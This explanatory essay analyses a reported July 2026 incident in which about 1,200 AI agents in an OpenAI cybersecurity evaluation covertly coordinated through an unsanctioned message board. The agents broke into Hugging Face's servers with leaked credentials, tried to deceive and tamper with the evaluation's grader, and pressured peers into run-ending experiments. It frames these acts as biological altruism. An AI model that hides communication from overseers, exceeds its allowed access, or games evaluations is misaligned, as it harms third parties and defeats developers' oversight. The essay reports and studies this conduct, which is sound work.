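# AI agents that pool information at the expense of their own runs

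## What does it mean for an AI agent to give up its own run for shared knowledge?

In July 2026, an AI agent with the handle 53927 had little computation left for its task. It agreed to run a test that might end its attempt for good, so that other agents would learn the result. Its record stops right after the test, and within about ten minutes the other agents were warning each other not to repeat it.

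The account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. That week, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through an unsanctioned message board. AI agents sometimes pool their findings in this way even when doing so harms their own tasks. Describing what 53927 gave up, and for whom, requires terms from computing and from evolutionary biology, where people have argued since the 1960s about helping that harms the helper.

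### Agents, runs and scores

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. It reads a task, then repeatedly writes out some reasoning, issues a command and reads the result. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instructions to the submission or the cut-off. Each run receives a grade, called its score, and has a budget, the amount of computation it may still use. The July agents often stated their remaining budgets when they asked for or offered help.

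Developers often start many runs of one trained model at the same time. These copies share the same weights, but each sees only its own instructions and history, so what one copy discovers doesn't reach the others unless it has some way to tell them. METR attributes about 95% of the July agents to a single unreleased OpenAI research model (the internal model) and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, so most of the agents were copies of one another.

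Developers use a run's score differently in training and in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and a training algorithm uses the scores as reward, adjusting the model's weights so that the kinds of action that led to high scores become more likely. In an evaluation, developers only want to know what the model can do, so they record the score and leave the weights unchanged.

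The July runs were evaluations on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, so an agent could not directly improve its model by passing or damage it by failing. It may well have acted as if it could, because earlier training in which scores did count had shaped it. Reinforcement learning of the internal model had begun in May or June, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

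### Who gains and who loses

Biologists classify social behaviour by its effects. The usual scheme, which West, Griffin and Gardner describe in *Social semantics* (2007), goes back to William Hamilton's work of 1964. A behaviour is social if it affects both the individual that performs it (the actor) and another individual (the recipient). Each may gain or lose, which gives four kinds of social behaviour. In biology, gaining or losing means having more or fewer offspring. Agents have no offspring, so in the examples below it means a run having a higher or lower chance of a passing score.

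| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit: two agents agree that each will keep a background process going for the other, in case one of them crashes | Selfishness: an agent's jobs clog a queue that a peer needs, and it ignores requests to pause |
| Actor loses | Altruism: 53927 runs a test that may end its own run, and the others learn what happens | Spite (invented example): an agent uses up its own budget on wrecking another agent's files |

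The evidence for these cells is uneven. For the mutual-benefit case, METR quotes both the offer and the acceptance, though such trades made up a very small part of the traffic. The selfishness case rests on a message published by OpenAI in which one agent complained about another, and the complaint doesn't show whether the offender gained anything or was merely careless. METR reports no confirmed case of spite, though agents sometimes suspected it. One found that files it had asked others to leave alone had been changed, and blamed an agent that was either reckless or malicious. But in an impersonation case METR describes, the offender admitted that it had confused two names.

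West and colleagues attach two rules to the counting, and both of them change verdicts about agents.

One rule is to count harms and benefits over the actor's whole lifetime. A favour that harms the actor at first but benefits it more later is mutual benefit, which is why West and colleagues object to the term "reciprocal altruism" for helping those who will help back. For an AI agent, that lifetime is its run. Helping others can be mutual benefit if the help is returned before submission, but help that is useful only after submission can't benefit the helper, because it has stopped running.

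The other rule is that the effect must be absolute, meaning that the actor's gain or loss is measured against what it would otherwise have had, not against what its neighbours have. West and colleagues illustrate this with a group of two, in which an effort of *x* yields 3*x*, shared equally. Suppose one of two agents spends an hour of its budget on a tool that saves the pair three hours, an hour and a half each. The builder ends up half an hour better off than if it had built nothing, and its idle partner an hour and a half better off. Some biologists would call the builder's behaviour "weakly altruistic" because it has fallen behind its partner, but under the absolute rule this is mutual benefit. Much of the building around the message board probably had this form, including the scripts for sending files in pieces, which served their makers as well as everyone else.

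### Two senses of altruism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Biological Altruism* explains that biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's, whatever the actor intended. In everyday speech, the word applies only to acts done with the conscious intention of helping. Psychological altruism is a slightly stricter version of the everyday notion, and means helping out of concern for the other's good for its own sake. Biological and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. For example, a person who helps a stranger out of pure kindness and ends up better off for it is a psychological altruist but not a biological one.

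Whether an agent's act is altruistic is a separate question from its motive, but the two are easy to confuse because agents write out their reasoning and sometimes use the word "altruistic" in it. One agent was preparing an experiment whose result would arrive only after its own run had ended. In METR's paraphrase, it reasoned that it would never see the evidence but that providing it was altruistic. Another agent, asked to risk its run, wrote: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Both acts belong in the same cell of the table, even though the first agent's reasoning sounds like kindness and the second's like obedience.

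I̶t̶ ̶w̶o̶u̶l̶d̶

 be a mistake to treat either passage as settling the motive. A model trained on human writing has learned which words people use in such a situation, and it may produce them whatever process drives the act. There is also a problem of selection. METR had some 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, and it warns that the anecdotes this turned up may paint too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning.

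"Altruistic-looking" therefore fits what 53927 did. It means that the act put one run at risk and gave other runs something useful, without assuming what, if anything, the agent cared about. Words like "agreed" and "volunteered" need the same caution because they describe messages that an agent sent and actions that followed.

Even a trustworthy account of an agent's reasons would only help explain how the agent comes to act as it does. Why training produced a model that reasons and acts this way is a separate question, and the agent need not have any insight into it. For the same distinction in animal behaviour, West and colleagues recall Niko Tinbergen's study of black-headed gulls, which clear broken eggshells out of their nests. The gulls do this by removing objects that are very light, frilly-edged and white or egg-coloured, and the behaviour exists because it makes the brood harder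 for predators to find.

### Which unit bears the cost?

So far the run has played the part of the individual animal. That is a choice, and other choices give other verdicts.

Whether an agent like 53927 made a sacrifice depends on whether we count by runs, by the group or by tasks. Between runs, 53927 lost whatever chance it still had, and others gained a warning. But the agents on the message board, taken as a group, used one nearly exhausted run to learn that a certain test was fatal, which seems more like a sensible use of that run than a sacrifice. METR describes another agent that handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. That was a gift from one run to another, but if we count by tasks, it was a continuation of the same work.

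A copy that helps another copy at its own expense is altruistic in the biological sense, as long as each run counts as a separate actor. The biological definition counts only the actor's own offspring, so an animal that gives up breeding to raise her sister's young is an altruist even though she shares genes with them. The shared genes help explain why such behaviour spreads, but they don't cancel the cost to her. The objection that helping a copy is helping oneself holds only if the whole set of copies counts as a single actor. In that case, the term "altruism" doesn't apply because there is no separate recipient.

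The agents' own reasoning sometimes moved between these units. One agent, under pressure to keep a promise to risk its run, wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget. A few lines later it was reckoning by the expected aggregate across agents, and on that basis it decided to go ahead. (METR is not certain that it did.)

The weights are a different unit again, and in an evaluation a failed run leaves them exactly as they were. Indirect effects are possible: METR did not investigate whether the internal model might have fed into later products, for example by generating training data for them. What did affect the internal model was OpenAI's response to the whole affair. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. If being run and copied is to a set of weights what offspring are to an animal, the agents' joint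 project went very badly for the weights, and it would have done so whichever runs had passed. I̶

t is doubtful, though, that the comparison stretches that far.

### Three degrees of cost

Reports of agents "helping each other" cover acts with very different prices.

An agent gives up almost nothing when it posts a finding it already has. The post takes only a line of text, and where each run is graded on its own task, another run's success doesn't hurt the agent's own result. METR found that most sharing on the message board was of this sort, given freely and with no clear benefit to the giver's task. Whether it counts as altruism depends on the definition. West and colleagues require the actor to lose something, while Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, uses the same four types but allows an act to be altruistic even if the actor loses nothing. The stricter definition is better here, since otherwise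 every passing remark would count as a sacrifice.

Some of this sharing was unintentional. OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for its own later use and other agents found it. West and colleagues give a similar example of a beetle that feeds on elephant dung. They don't call this cooperation, because the elephant does not produce dung for the beetle's sake.

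Other help, such as reviewing a peer's work, uses budget that the agent could have spent on its own task. How much the agent loses depends on what it could otherwise have achieved with that budget, which in July was often very little. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The helper may also hope to benefit later. One agent considered looking into a problem for a peer and noted that "our task doesn't benefit", but added that the group might find something generally useful if somebody's time were freed.

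The most extreme acts put the run's whole chance of success at risk. METR calls these self-risking experiments, meaning tests that endanger an agent's own task in order to inform the others. It is easy to overestimate how much the run loses. If a run still has a chance *s* of passing, and the test has a chance *p* of ruining it, the expected loss is *p* × *s*. A run with a 60% chance of passing that accepts a 20% risk of ruin gives up 12 percentage points. A run with a 2% chance that accepts a 90% risk gives up less than 2 points, although its end looks far more dramatic. 53927 had so little budget left that it was probably closer to the second case.

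The agents' estimates of *s* could also be badly wrong. Many of those that took such risks called themselves "poisoned", meaning that they expected to fail because they had already seen the answer illegitimately during their run. One of them, with a very large budget left, concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agents were mistaken about how OpenAI graded their work, and as METR understands it, they could still have passed. That agent may therefore have given up a pass while believing it was giving up almost nothing.

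## How did OpenAI's isolated agents become a group in July 2026?

Within five days of one agent's request for help, about 1,200 of the July agents had written to each other, divided up work and sometimes asked each other's permission before acting.

Nearly everything known about this comes from METR's investigation and OpenAI's technical report, both published on 26 August. They are not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the data for both, drew on METR's findings and could remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

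### What the investigators had to work with

The three investigators visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, and their understanding changed a great deal between visits. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

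On the third visit, OpenAI provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators again drew 100 messages at random and could now link 99 of them to an agent in their set. They also had a copy of the board, in which they identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

The coverage is good, but the interpretation is less reliable. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They caught it overlooking a large amount of data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and they expect other errors remain. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out. One researcher jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace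 investigation* (2026).

The message counts are more reliable than the explanations of why an agent waited or hurried. The counts come from the board itself, while the explanations usually rest on a passage that Sol selected and summarised.

OpenAI also limited what METR could print. It let METR quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others, and it removed budget sizes and some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its findings.

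The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI's account is the only source for the earlier months.

### Notes left during training

OpenAI's account begins with tasks it had set up wrongly. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. While looking for a way round this, it happened to leave a file in an internal service that supplied software to many agents. On 12 May, another agent lacked a file of protein data and left a note on the same service, asking whoever found the file to upload it. According to Eastland's Bloomberg report of a talk by two OpenAI employees, *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had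 forgotten to include the file. On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that the agents were communicating. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents working on ExploitGym and using the service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the whole service down. OpenAI took it offline and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy, which wiped the messages.

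According to OpenAI's report, the leaders of incident response did not yet realise that the board existed or why the messages mattered when it was removed, so its removal looks more like a by-product of repairs than a decision to break up a group. The first message on the rebuilt service dates from the afternoon of 8 July, two days after the removal. Eastland instead writes that safety staff shut down the board and that the agents found a new way to communicate weeks later.

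The new agents could not read the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the internal model while the first boards were in use, and OpenAI thinks this made the agents more likely to think of a message board in July.

### From one request to 1,200 agents

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym over the following days. By late afternoon on 8 July, a few of them were exchanging messages in one part of the service. About five hours later, another agent independently started the board that nearly all the agents eventually used.

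The agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same service, so it posted a line that named its task and the obstacle and ended with "SEEK_IDEA".

Other agents soon found the line and worked out how to post their own. Outsiders would struggle to understand such a terse message, but METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR suggests that the agents already shared that context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. The founder doesn't seem to have realised that it had started the messaging. In METR's paraphrase, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the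 same time and were a collective.

METR reports the benchmark developers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's models having solved all but 198 of the tasks (22% of the benchmark) at least once. Some of the recorded successes may have used a different route.

Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. More agents arrived as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had taken part. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Sol's reading of the transcripts.

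On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. In the attack that followed over the next three days, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its servers and copy private data, mostly hoping to learn how their own runs would be graded.

If the "tens of thousands" of agents that OpenAI launched numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them ever used the board. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of taking part could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it did. The July group therefore shows what the internal model does when it is stuck and has plenty of time, which may be quite different from what it usually does.

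The group shrank even faster than it had grown. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Sol had picked out as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs, because it had not seen them discuss many budgets running out at the same time.

### Questions, files and mailboxes

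Apart from files, the agents mostly exchanged questions and answers. METR sorted messages by their opening words and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 messages about who should do what. The sorting is crude, and the first category includes greetings and acknowledgements as well as findings. Agents usually signed with a handle and told others how to label a reply. Those that found they had the same task sometimes formed teams.

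Files were too long for one message, so agents split each one into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted them separately. METR identified 5,855 files and reassembled about three quarters of them. The rest were incomplete or damaged, so recipients may have had trouble with some of them too.

Mailboxes became a convention among the agents with nobody in charge of it. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created and announced a place on the board for messages addressed to itself, but nobody ever wrote there. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded. A few minutes afterwards it tried to leave a message in a teammate's mailbox, found that the teammate didn't have one, and went back to the main list. The teammate began using the new mailbox about five hours later. Then an agent outside the team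 looked at one of these mailboxes, decided that its own would be easier to read than the full board, and copied the pattern. Its mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

### HOLD, VETO and signatures

The agents also developed rules for sharing things that several of them might want to change. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action.

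These rules sometimes worked well. One team that was trying to tamper with the evaluation kept a shared file that only its owner was supposed to write to. When the file disappeared and the owner did not answer, a teammate with a copy weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. It recalled a precedent in which another agent had waited for a time before acting, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

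In another case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, using someone else's account that it could reach through a hacked computer. It asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. METR thinks the second agent was itself probably taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

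All of this depended on agents being who they claimed to be, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted as another, some agents began to use digital signatures. The sender adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and readers check it against a public key that the sender posted earlier. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was entitled to the name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Most of the group had already stopped running before signing began, so nearly all of its joint work had relied on names that nobody could verify.

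### The founder's successor

About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with a larger budget introduced itself and asked the board's founder for its notes. The founder posted an encoded file with its findings and the state of its projects. The founder kept running for a while and later tested other agents' results, but the newcomer took over the organising.

The successor soon decided to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents. Most of these assignments were for projects meant to deceive or tamper with the evaluation. It also had some long-running agents recruit others for experiments that put the participants' own runs at risk. METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during the periods when it was active, starting at perhaps 20% on 9 July and falling to about 5% by 11 July. Recipients often passed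 on parts of their assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor.

The successor was probably closer to a very active organiser than to a boss, in a crowd where anyone could propose work and most agents chose their own. Axios's description of a "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss is too strong. Other agents sent about nine tenths of the assignments, and the successor was not one of the main coordinators of the group's largest undertaking, the attack on Hugging Face. One of those coordinators was the agent that had first managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Many participants do not seem to have waited for orders. Sol examined 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour and found that only 25 appeared to have done so at least partly because of a direct assignment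 or a division of labour. METR also warns that Sol may have made the agents' activities look more coordinated than they were.

### Where coordination broke down

The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Obeying a HOLD was voluntary, and one agent that did so noted that many others were not and had probably overloaded a shared queue. The agent whose files another had changed had to restore them quickly to keep a job from running with the wrong contents.

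VETO could be just as meaningless. One agent announced a plan with higher stakes than usual and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in time, so the agent treated the silence as permission.

Agents spread mistakes through the board as easily as discoveries. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and they wanted to know when this would happen next. An early theory was that the computers restarted when they ran short of memory, but other agents then reported restarts when memory was plentiful. One agent then announced a regular pattern on very little evidence and told a whole team to prepare for a particular time. The prediction was wrong, and others quickly pointed this out. Later, another agent measured the gap between two large waves of restarts, forecast a third and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no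 restarts came at the predicted time.

Open criticism corrected some of these errors, and one agent eventually built an automatic log of when restarts happened. But the agents never corrected the false belief about grading that led some of them to consider themselves poisoned. They got this belief from their reading of the benchmark's published paper, and much of the group's work went into overcoming an obstacle that OpenAI had never put in place. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so a thousand of them reading that paper may have been little better than one at spotting the mistake.

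METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent probably would not have reached alone. But the group was also looking for a general way to deceive the evaluation, and had not found one by 13 July. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Free-riding and trade

With so much information available, an agent could have free-ridden by using what others found without doing a share of the work. METR considered two ways this might happen. An agent might work only on its own task while encouraging others to do the broadly useful work, or it might try to get agents with different tasks to help with its task. METR noticed neither. Agents did prefer work that would also help them, and a small fraction stuck to their own tasks, but many joined a shared project without much thought about whether they would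 benefit.

This is weaker evidence than if METR had searched for free-riding and found none. METR ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, including one for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to their own task, but none for free-riding. An agent that read the board, took what it needed and returned to its own task without contributing would be a free-rider, but it would not fit either of the forms METR describes.

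Explicit trade was rare, perhaps because agents gave most things away and seldom had a reason to bargain. When the successor asked for the founder's notes, it did offer credit and collaboration in return. But in the reasoning METR quotes, the founder doesn't consider what it would get in exchange.

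## What did the agents that risked their own runs give up, and what did the others gain?

The board's founder gave up very little by handing over its notes. Other agents risked their whole runs on experiments so that the group could learn something. METR's three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, describe about half a dozen of these experiments in some detail and mention many more.

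The experiments concerned the grader, the task environment, or the logs. An agent working alone would have had little reason to try most of them, because it would never see what happened after it submitted its work or crashed. The result is lost unless another agent is still running and can receive it.

The table gives the basic facts of each case, with budgets only in rough terms. (In the name EARLY[big], METR has put "[big]" in place of a part that OpenAI removed.)

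| Agent | Budget left | Thought itself poisoned? | Who asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First volunteers, 9 July | Little | Not stated | Nobody in particular | A few got a report to the board after submitting |
| 49903 | Near its end | Not stated | Nobody; the idea was its own | Withdrew minutes before submitting |
| 53927 | Small | Not stated | Another agent, 62370 | Fell silent; its record stops after the test |
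| URI23816B | Probably little | Not stated | A recruiter | Submitted, and its report arrived |
| The "permadeath" volunteer | Probably little | Yes | Its team | Decided to go ahead; result not stated |
| KAM1196A | Not stated | Yes | A coordinator, then ARVO36861B | Decided to go ahead; not confirmed |
| EARLY[big] | Very large | Yes | Several agents | Agreed; result unknown |

### Reports they would never read

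On 9 July, agent 49903 suggested that agents arrange for a report about the grader to reach the board after they had submitted. METR notes that the agent doing this gained nothing from it. The agent also risked failing its own task, because a malfunction could disrupt the grading.

Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. One first considered whether it might be allowed to keep working after its submission and so see the result. It concluded that it probably would not, and wrote: "diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." This is more informative than a plain statement of goodwill because the agent looked for a benefit to itself, found none, and went ahead anyway.

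Early on, agents caused false alarms by accidentally triggering their own reports, which confused the others, and then apologised on the board. Later, a few reports arrived that clearly came from the grading itself. They contained almost no detail, but they proved that information from a run could still reach the other agents after it had ended. The volunteers were about to finish anyway, so most of them probably gave up little, though they put their grades at some risk. METR doesn't say how many failed as a result.

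As agent 49903 approached its own submission, it had a more ambitious version of the experiment in mind. It estimated the risk of spoiling its task at more than 10%, then at perhaps more than 20%, and the chance that the experiment would help at less than 5%. It decided to keep things simple and deleted what it had prepared.

Agent 49903 seems to have dropped the idea simply because its own task might suffer, even though it had proposed the idea and others had by then carried it out at their own risk. METR's reading is that 49903 judged the discovery not valuable enough to justify the risk to its task. But the 5% in the quoted passage seems to be the chance that the experiment would rescue 49903's own task if its existing answer was wrong, and the result's value to other agents doesn't appear in the passage. Of the agents in METR's cases, 49903 is the only one that clearly withdrew.

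### The agent that did not report back

The test that probably ended 53927's run grew out of a post on the board early on 9 July. An agent called 10147 reported that its computer had crashed and restarted in a strange way, and asked whether anyone could make this happen on purpose. Other agents were interested because they hoped such restarts would help one of the group's projects, but a computer that crashed might never restart.

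METR describes 62370 as urging 53927 to try. But 62370's message was a reply that opened with "YES_PLEASE_VOLUNTEER", so 53927 may have raised the possibility first. 62370 told 53927 to make a backup and announce the exact method, acknowledged that 53927 would be risking its small remaining budget, and said others would monitor the board.

The group learned something only because 53927 had told the board what it was about to do, which let the others interpret its silence and know which test to avoid. They soon changed their warnings from "LIKELY_PERMANENT" to "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT", apparently with no new evidence except more silence. They were probably right, because 53927's transcript breaks off just when it also disappeared from the board. METR cautions that an unknown share of its transcripts stop too early, so the break would prove little by itself.

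METR quotes none of 53927's reasoning. Whether it considered its remaining budget worth keeping is therefore unknown, as is whether it thought itself poisoned.

### How recruiters chose

After the first volunteers, the experiments on the grader largely stopped until the founder's successor made them a priority. The successor put a series of recruiters in charge and told them to find agents near the end of their budgets. METR saw this arrangement in many cases. A recruiter with time left could collect results from one short-lived volunteer after another. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt writes that the agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to deliberately end their runs.

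Recruiters also told poisoned agents that they would fail anyway and so had nothing to lose. Because agents believed that poisoned runs would fail, they also tried to protect runs that were still clean. DUPB, an agent that wasn't poisoned, asked GSTX[big] whether it could use a new technique involving the logs. GSTX[big] warned it not to try yet, because a failed attempt might poison it and its clean score was more valuable. Agents sometimes warned newcomers as well, so that they wouldn't see their answers by accident. The group had no central plan for this, but its members tended to direct risks towards runs they considered worthless and away from runs they thought could still pass.

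On 10 July recruiters found several volunteers for the experiments on the grader, but none of them seems to have got a report back. Early the next day a recruiter found URI23816B, which looked especially promising. A dozen or more agents seem to have offered it suggestions, files and corrections. After it submitted, a report reached the board describing one detail of how the grader worked, which later agents used to design their own experiments.

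Some of the advice was bad. URI23816B and other agents received the false forecast of a third wave of restarts. METR doesn't say whether this led URI23816B to end its run sooner.

### "Permadeath" and "honor commit"

Experiments on the task environment were more dangerous. If an experiment failed, the agent that volunteered would lose something it needed and, in METR's view, almost certainly fail its task.

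One volunteer received permission on the condition "if_you_accept_permadeath". ("Permadeath" is a video game term for a character's permanent death.) The volunteer believed that it was poisoned, and reasoned that it should help because it had no way to repair its own position. It also noted that it had explicit permission and that the team was asking for the test. It decided to go ahead, but METR does not report what happened next.

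KAM1196A was more reluctant. It promised to run a similar test, then tried to delay it by two hours. ARVO36861B pressed it to keep its word ("please honor commit"), arguing that it was already poisoned, so there was "NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". METR believes "oracle" means the information the test would produce.

This seems to have worked, at least on the reasoning of KAM1196A, the agent whose gut feeling was against throwing away its budget. It noted that the act was irreversible, but also that "continuity and fairness says go". It counted its poisoning as lowering the value of its own run, and concluded that it would honour the promise. So the promise mattered to its decision as well as the expected benefit to others, since an agent that was only adding up benefits would not have needed to consider fairness.

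The evidence for this case is incomplete. METR reconstructed the recruiter's message from two fragments that it believes belong together, and it isn't sure that KAM1196A ran the test. METR also reports that on the morning of 11 July, KAM1196A made progress on a project concerning the logs and then, in METR's tentative paraphrase, reasoned that it might be able to pass. METR doesn't date the exchange with ARVO36861B. If the exchange came before that morning, KAM1196A either had not kept its promise or had survived the test. If it came afterwards, ARVO36861B told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, even though KAM1196A had recently seen a chance of passing.

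EARLY[big] did not fit the recruiters' usual profile because, although poisoned, it still had a very large budget. It objected that ending its run for an experiment would forfeit its chance. Other agents replied with "GO" and "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It then agreed, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. In the passages METR prints, it learned nothing new about its prospects between objecting and agreeing; the other agents had only told it to go ahead. METR found this case late in its investigation and could not determine how the experiment went.

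The investigators differ slightly on how common such pressure was. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents "often" pressured each other into these sacrifices, "in a very human way". METR's report says that recruiters "sometimes" applied significant pressure. Neither gives a figure for how often this happened or how many agents refused. Refusals would be harder to find, because METR's search for agents that helped their peers would have missed an agent that ignored a recruiter and went back to work.

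### Motives for joining the attack

METR counts motives only for a different decision, whether to join the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged every motive it found for the 100 agents from the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. on 11 July, so an agent could have several.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
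| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting part of the task environment | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

Sol also picked a main motive for each agent. For about 60% it was learning about the grader, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or transcripts. All other motives, including helping peers, accounted for roughly a tenth. METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail and warns that they may contain errors.

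The one-fifth figure doesn't measure how many agents were willing to sacrifice themselves. Agents could join the attack without risking their runs. The 97 that wanted information about the grader could have wanted it for their own tasks, for everybody's, or for both, so they can't be counted as selfish. The tags also depend on what each agent happened to write down, and an agent that helped routinely might never have mentioned it.

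Public accounts of sacrifice describe the volunteers fairly well, but the figures suggest that the typical agent that joined the attack did so mainly to get something that would also help it pass. Mother Jones reported that agents were "sacrificing" themselves for the benefit of the "swarm". It quoted Andrew Hall, who researches the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Hall found the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals one of the most striking parts of the findings, and gave "rational sacrifice" as an example.

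### The ledger

Nobody has published a count of the runs these experiments ended. METR writes of "a number of cases" in which volunteers crashed, broke or ended their own runs while providing useful information, and Cotra writes of "several" volunteers whose runs ended prematurely. METR's search for agents helping their peers found "many" experiments in which agents risked their own runs, but its appendices don't give a count either. METR did count 351 messages that looked like reports sent after submission, but it expects that most of these were false alarms, because it couldn't tell whether an agent had already submitted when it sent a message.

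The closest thing to a count of lost runs comes from the evening of 9 July, when ARVO66040 warned the board to stop an experiment involving the logs because all the agents running it had suddenly gone silent. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not confirm that the experiment was responsible, and one or more of the seven may have stopped for unrelated reasons.

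Another agent, TGA14565NEW, stopped about 22 seconds after it succeeded at a related experiment, probably because it had made a fatal mistake. This was less clearly a sacrifice, because agents working on the logs also hoped to use the results for their own tasks. A volunteer might have taken the same risk even if no other agent had stood to benefit. The agents that set up reports for after their submission had no hope that the reports would help with their own tasks.

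The runs also turned out to be worth less than they looked, though none of the agents could have known this at the time. METR thinks the agents that stopped together early on 12 July probably had no chance to submit. An agent with a large budget left on 11 July might therefore have lost it within a day anyway. If EARLY[big] ended its run on 11 July, it may have given up hours of work rather than the many days its budget suggested.

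The other agents gained most clearly from the warning that followed 53927's test. It made them much more cautious about trying to force restarts, which probably saved some runs. 53927 gave up only a small remaining budget, which was little compared with that gain. URI23816B's detail about the grader helped less. Later agents used it to plan further experiments, but METR does not report that it helped any of them pass.

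The experiments on the task environment may have produced nothing. The agents hoped for a particular response from OpenAI's systems, but METR never saw them get it and considers it plausible that the whole plan was unfounded. If so, the volunteers risked their tasks for a result they couldn't have gotten, and the others could have learned at most that the plan didn't work.

By 13 July the group had not found the general way past the grader that most of this work was meant to find. When 53927's test was classed as altruistic, the others' gain meant a better chance of a passing score. By that measure, 53927's is the only one of these cases in which the gain is easy to see. The other volunteers may have meant to help just as much, but METR reports no passes that came from what the group learned from them.

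### Nothing to lose?

The poisoned agents had reason to believe that the grader would check how they had obtained their answer. They had the benchmark's paper, and their own task instructions stated that any approach other than the intended one would fail.

But as METR understands it, there was no such check, and an agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the answer it had obtained illegitimately. According to Greenblatt, the agents had developed a way to get such answers for any task within four hours. Most of the self-risking experiments therefore took place after the group already had everything it needed to pass. (These passes would have broken the rules of the exercise, and OpenAI would have learned nothing from them about the agents' abilities. They count as losses only from the agents' side.)

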